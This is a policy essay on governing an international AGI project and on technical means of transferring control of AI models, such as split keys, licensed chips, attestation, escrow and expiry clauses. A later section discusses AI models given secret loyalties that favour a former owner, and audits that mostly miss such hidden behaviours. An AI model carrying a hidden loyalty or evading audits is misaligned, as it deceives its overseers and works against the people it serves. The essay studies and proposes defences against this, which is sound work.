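MacAskill and Hadshar consider Intelsat a promising model for an international AGI project because communications satellites and AGI are both mainly commercial but also strategically important. They suggest that a small group of allies could quickly sign an interim agreement and leave harder questions for later. Members would have weighted votes, and important decisions would need more than a simple majority. AI companies could continue to develop the technology under contract, as satellite makers did. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international project is the right approach, and they leave open who should join and how members should divide the benefits.

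MacAskill worked out a more specific version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A few democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and members would ban training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill is not confident in all the details, and he described the note as closer to work in progress when he posted it online as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026).

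With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any simple-majority vote by itself. If important decisions required a two-thirds majority, it would also need about 31% of the other members' votes. The other members' influence would therefore depend largely on which decisions counted as important.

Reallocating votes by use could work less well for AI than for satellites. A country with many chips could run far more copies of an AI system than its neighbours, and would gain votes over how everyone else could use it. A cap like Intelsat's 40% would limit the largest user's votes, but countries that could afford little computing power would still have few.

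### A CERN for AI

Another possible model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote and contributes according to its national income. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2018.

This design would give small countries much more power than Intelsat's did. It would also be harder for the United States to accept. In a project with 25 members, the United States would have 4% of the votes but would probably pay more than any other member.

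CERN's openness suits research on how to test AI systems or make them safe, but it would be dangerous to publish the weights of a model that could help people design weapons. CERN's budget of roughly $1.6 billion a year is only about 2% of Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months. A laboratory with that budget could do a lot of safety research but could not train and run frontier models for its members' economies.

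### One project or several

The case for a public option is that more than one AI system should exist, whereas an international project with a monopoly would leave only one. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would end the race between developers, leaving more time to make AI systems safe.

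If one government or group seized control of a single centralised project, nobody else would have a comparable system with which to resist. MacAskill proposes reducing this risk by dividing control over the chips and weights among the project's members. That would help only if no member could run the system alone, but the United States would probably host many of the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that centralising AGI development may be undesirable and avoidable. Several public projects would be harder to seize than one, though they could not prevent a race.

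A shared project may also find it harder to keep its technology secret. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading might be impossible, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. If each member had an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, a five-member project would have about a 23% chance of a leak that year, and a 20-member project about 64%. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full access only to a few founding members, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. This would make leaks less likely but leave most of the world with little control.

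### Why would the leading country join?

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite system alone, and its allies were not pressing it to share. It chose an international system largely to impress developing countries and beat the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations.

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. American AI companies need TSMC's chips, and TSMC has no substitute for the machines it buys from the Dutch company ASML. A joint project could also share the cost and attract foreign researchers who would not work on an American one. These are good reasons to cooperate, but the United States already gets much of the benefit by buying chips and hiring people.

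Intelsat also began before any private company owned a worldwide satellite network, whereas AI companies already have customers, shareholders and data centres. A government that wanted to join an international AI project would have to buy these companies, hire them as contractors or restrict what they could build, and the companies could lobby against all three.

China is a harder problem for an international AI project than the Soviet Union was for Intelsat. The Soviet rival to Intelsat stayed small, whereas Chinese companies already make some of the best open-weight models. If China stayed out, a ban on training frontier models outside the project would not give the project a monopoly. If China joined, the United States would have to share its most important technology with its main rival.

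The timing of an offer also matters. The United States gave up future votes in Intelsat because it expected to lose its lead anyway. If American leaders come to believe that AI will widen their lead, they will have much less reason to make the same trade.

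## Designing systems and contracts so that control can be handed over

States and companies may find it easier to agree on how control of an AI system could change hands before anyone knows who will be ahead. The agreement has to work years later, when whoever controls the system may no longer want to give it up. Engineers have proposed building part of such an agreement into the weights and the chips, so that a holder who refuses to cooperate can't keep running the system. Contracts and laws would have to cover the rest of the agreement.

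### Splitting the key to the weights

A company can encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among n holders so that any k of them can unlock the file together, while a smaller group learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose that the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The company picks a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each holder one point on it:

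- the company: 12 (at x = 1)
- the regulator: 21 (at x = 2)
- a court: 34 (at x = 3)
- a foreign partner: 51 (at x = 4)
- a public trustee: 72 (at x = 5)

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its starting value, 7. Two holders cannot, because their points fit curves with any starting value. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the starting value.

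A company, a regulator, a court, a trustee and a foreign partner might each hold part of the key to a model's weights, with any three able to unlock them and any three able to block a transfer by refusing. If the company won't hand the model to a public agency, the regulator, court and trustee can unlock it without the company. But if one government appoints all three, it effectively controls the key alone. The company could also join with the foreign partner and the trustee to move the model abroad against the wishes of the regulator and the court.

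Requiring four holders to agree would stop both plans, but any two could then block a transfer, so the company would need only one ally to keep its model.

The threshold also determines how well the arrangement withstands loss and theft. The figures below assume that each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing their part of the key and a 5% chance of having it stolen.

| Holders needed to unlock | Holders needed to block | Chance that losses lock everyone out | Chance that thieves can unlock the weights |
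|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Even experts can choose the wrong threshold. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) describes an election in which an association of cryptographers needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the votes. One of them lost his key, so nobody could ever learn the result. For the rerun, the association required only two of the three trustees, which removed the original rule's protection against two trustees colluding.

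Split control is a mature technique for protecting small secrets. The internet's domain name system depends on a master key that its operators use only in formal ceremonies. In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2017), one of seven key-holders at a site in Virginia, describes helping to open a safe-deposit box of smart cards and calls the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful".

The technique is less mature for AI models, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. The company may also have kept an unencrypted copy from training. If it divided the key itself, as in the example, it also knows the whole key. OwnYourAI's *TCSS* summarises research on a way for several organisations to share a model's key without one party creating and distributing the parts, and to trace holders who secretly combine theirs.

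Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project would split the model's weights among the founding countries, if technically feasible, and require two-thirds of those countries to agree before anyone could unlock them. MacAskill suggests nine founders, so any six could unlock the weights. Although the United States would have a majority of the votes, it would need five other countries to agree before it could use the model. Leaders of the founding countries would also have kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take the project for itself, but it could still do so if it copied the weights while they were unlocked.

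### Chips that need a current licence

Special chips could protect weights while they are in use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design that they call flexHEG. With a licensing rule, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sees all the data and instructions that go in and out.
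2. The guarantee processor allows large computations only while it has a current licence, signed by an agreed number of key-holders.
3. The licence expires after, say, three months. If the owner doesn't get a new one, the chip stops doing this work.
4. After a lawful transfer, the key-holders issue the next licences to the new owner.

If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor can encrypt weights before they leave the device so that only approved chips can unlock them. A company that expected a public takeover could still send its weights abroad, but it couldn't run them on ordinary chips there. The approved chips could also prove roughly where they are.

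FlexHEG is much less mature than key splitting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the devices as conceptual, with uncertain timelines and a lot of research still to do. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, older chips would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034.

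Petrie and Aarne also describe a quicker version, in which manufacturers update the built-in software of existing chips so that the chips need regular permission to keep running. This might not require new hardware, but someone with physical access and enough skill could get around it. Separate devices could also be attached to existing chips, though they would be easier to disconnect than a built-in processor.

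Even a perfect device would control only the chips that contain it, so a country that can make its own chips could leave the system by producing chips without it. Using a simple model, Petrie and colleagues suggest that states would still keep to an agreement under three conditions. Cheating must give a state no more than a 75% chance of winning the race, states must see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they must value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. States that expect AI to give the winner lasting dominance might well value winning more than that.

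### Proving which model is running

A public owner, or a regulator of a privately owned company, may want to check that a data centre is running the model it approved. The approved model gets a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight. When the model starts, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key inside the chip. An inspector can then check the signature remotely and compare the two fingerprints without seeing the weights.

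Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by processing it in a secure part of the hardware that can prove its identity. Companies already sell chips with such features. But according to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 the versions for AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which is how large models usually run. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

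Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working demonstration in which the custodian of a valuable model lends it to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights, and the custodian receives reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does. During a slow handover, for example, a public trustee could hold the model and lend it in a similar way to the old company, which would keep serving customers until the new agency was ready. The paper is the developer's own account of an early prototype, so it is weak evidence that the method would resist a determined state or company.

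A matching fingerprint proves that a particular machine loaded the approved model, but not that the model is safe or that machines in other buildings aren't running a different one. The inspector also has to check the instructions and tools that the operator adds, because they can change the model's behavior considerably. Every update changes the fingerprint, so if an agency took a month to approve each version, users would spend that month on the old model, with any security flaws the update was meant to fix.

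### Retraining a transferred model

A new owner can retrain a model to follow new rules, and the computing power may be cheap. For a given model, the computing required depends mainly on the amount of text. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens and took 90 days, retraining on 10 billion tokens with the same chips would take about an hour and a half. Methods in which the model practises long tasks can require far more computing. Even so, computing is unlikely to be the main cost, because the new owner must also pay people who can write the rules, prepare examples and test the results.

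Testing is difficult because nobody can try every situation. Suppose the retrained model still follows its old rules in one conversation out of 10,000. If the agency tests it on 10,000 random conversations, it has a 37% chance of missing the problem. Some situations, such as a later dispute between the old and new owners, may never come up in random tests.

Retraining may also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites 2024 research in which behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in models survived later safety training. Training a new model from scratch avoids reusing the old weights, but it costs far more. The new model could also acquire the same behaviour if the agency reused the old training data or used the old model to help with the work.

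#### Hidden loyalties

The most serious version of this problem is a hidden loyalty, in which someone has deliberately made a system secretly favour a particular person or group. After a transfer, for instance, a model might work normally for a public agency but give its former owner an advantage when the agency negotiates with him. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes such loyalties from open ones, which critics, customers and governments can see and oppose. Published rules on whom a model obeys therefore do not protect against hidden loyalties.

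A company's leaders are well placed to create a secretly loyal AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that insiders have legitimate access to the systems and know them in detail, and that executives may face unusual temptation when AI capabilities jump. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that foreign states may have agents inside the companies. A planned transfer gives the outgoing owner another motive, and a year of parliamentary debate would leave plenty of time to act on it.

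Audits in 2025 and 2026 often missed hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had an AI investigator question the models and make ten guesses about each. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, but on the models hardest to audit, the average was only 22.2%. A real auditor would also have to work out which guess was right.

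Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because the investigator tended to miss the same things again. If each attempt had an independent 22.2% chance of success, ten attempts would find the behaviour about 92% of the time. On one model, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. Other tools found it in almost every attempt, so auditors should vary their methods.

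These results could understate or overstate how easily hidden behaviours would be found in a real transfer. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But the researchers gave their own models these behaviours through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a skilled insider would.

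Lamerton and Roger found that audits which only question a model mostly fail to detect a hidden loyalty. These audits do slightly better when auditors know whom the model favours, but checking the training data is more effective. A new owner would at least have a short list of suspects, including the founders, the main investors and perhaps the company's home government. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives this short list as one reason why hidden loyalties should be easier to defend against than AI systems with goals of their own. Another is that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can help check another's.

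Finding a secret loyalty in a model would not necessarily let the new owner remove it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats removal as an open research question. The safest plan is probably to keep the training data, records and earlier versions of the model somewhere the company can't alter them, starting long before anyone proposes a transfer.

### Deposits and expiry dates

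Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes require the supplier to leave a copy of the code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. A government could ask an AI company for the same when signing a large contract with the company or providing it with land and power. The deposit would have to include the model's weights, the training code and data, and instructions for running everything.

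The third party should test the deposit, since a company could leave an old or incomplete model. To do this, it could run the deposited copy and compare its fingerprint with that of the model serving customers. The company would also have to replace the deposit whenever it released a new model, because a copy could be badly out of date within a year. Each deposit is another copy that thieves could steal, though splitting the encryption key among several holders would reduce this risk. The agency would still need chips and skilled staff to use the deposited model.

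A deposit prepares for a transfer but doesn't require anyone to decide on one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless renewed. He thinks this is most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, which may include the governance of an AGI project. His draft treaty for such a project would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. He also says that making Intelsat's first agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join.

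If nobody acts, a company's right to run a powerful model ends at an expiry date but continues after a scheduled review. Suppose that the right depends on a law, and any new bill has a 12.5% chance of getting through Congress and past the president. Opponents would have a 12.5% chance of ending a right that continues by default, while supporters would have a 12.5% chance of renewing one that expires by default. With an expiry date, the same obstacles that protect private owners today would work against them. In practice, though, renewal can become routine, as it did for years with some of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

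MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would bring the review forward if AI developed quickly. For example, a limit equal to ten years of computing at today's rate would last only about two years if the world's computing capacity grew 3.4 times a year. A company might object that it couldn't plan around such a date, because the date would depend partly on what its rivals did.

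Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years because no generation has the right to bind the next. Madison replied that property would lose value if its legal protection kept expiring. AI investors could object to expiring control rights for the same reason.

### When a right to buy scares off investors

A state could negotiate an option to buy an AI company later at a price set by a formula. This would avoid a dispute over the price and could be much cheaper than paying market value. But investors who expect the state to use the option may refuse to build the company.

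Suppose investors can put $100 billion into a company that has a 20% chance of being worth $1 trillion in ten years and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, and they need an expected payout of $150 billion to justify the wait and the risk. The company's expected value is $200 billion, so they will invest. But if the state can buy the company for $400 billion if it succeeds, the expected payout falls to $80 billion, and they will not invest.

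In this example, a price of at least $750 billion would make the investment worthwhile again, because 20% of $750 billion is $150 billion. The state could instead keep the $400 billion price and pay the investors $70 billion at the start. It could also limit the option to particular events, such as a serious breach of safety rules. If investors thought there was only a 10% chance that the state would be entitled to buy a successful company, their expected payment would be $188 billion, so they would invest. An independent body would have to decide whether the event had occurred, just as a panel of experts must decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI if the company claims it has.

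British history shows how much the price formula matters. An 1844 law allowed the government to buy new railways after 21 years, in most cases for 25 times their average annual profit over the previous three years. Investors put large sums into railways soon afterwards. In 1882, Parliament let local authorities buy electricity companies after 21 years for little more than the value of their equipment, with nothing for future profits. Investment was slow, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Historians disagree about how much of the delay the law caused, since gas lighting was cheap and an electricity bubble had just burst. Still, the contrast fits the theory, because only the railway formula paid owners more if their company succeeded.

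Neither formula would suit an AI company well. A company that spends all its income on research may have almost no profit, so the railway formula would price it far too low. Its managers could also raise the price by cutting research for three years before the purchase. Its average share price over several years would be harder to manipulate, though the option to buy would hold that price down.

The state could encourage investment by promising never to take over the company, but it would give up an option it might later need badly. The promise may not reassure investors much, since a later parliament could break it and may have the legal power to compel a transfer. Once the data centres exist, the state will also be tempted to demand more, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. A limited right to take over the company at a fair price may therefore be more believable than a promise never to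 do so, because a future government would have less reason to break its terms.

The terms also have to be agreed early. The investors in the example would accept a price of $750 billion before they knew whether the company would succeed. Once it was worth $1 trillion, they would give up $250 billion by agreeing to the same terms.

### When the key-holders will not let go

Locks and licences that make a transfer possible can also prevent one. Suppose that a company's founders hold three of the five parts of the key to its model. A court could fine or imprison them for refusing to unlock it, but it couldn't open the file without them. If the model ran on sealed chips, the chips might erase their keys when officials seized the data centre. Petrie and colleagues mention this as a protection against seizure by an untrusted government, but it would work equally well against a lawful government.

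Whoever controls licences could also use them to keep out competitors. If the leading AI companies or their home governments chose who could run large models, they could deny a licence to a new public laboratory in the name of safety. A rule that chips may run only approved models would give similar power to whoever approved the models, and could shut out open-weight models altogether.

Key-holders might make their own position permanent. Petrie and Aarne note that an update to the chips could change the rules for accepting later updates. If updates need approval from three of five key-holders, three could vote to require all five in future, and any one holder could then block every further change. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling chips would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using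 the chips only to verify claims, not to enforce anything. Verification alone gives governments less coercive power, but it can't force a company to hand over a model.

Limited terms for key-holders would help, especially if different institutions chose their successors and no majority of holders could extend its own term. New holders would have to encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy every copy that the old one could open. If they only received new parts of the old key, three former holders who had kept their parts could still unlock the weights. The rules would also have to cover what happened if the holders' terms ended before anyone had replaced them. If the model shut down at that point, the old holders could use the threat of a shutdown to get their terms extended, so it would be better to keep existing services running but allow no training of a successor model until new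 holders took over.
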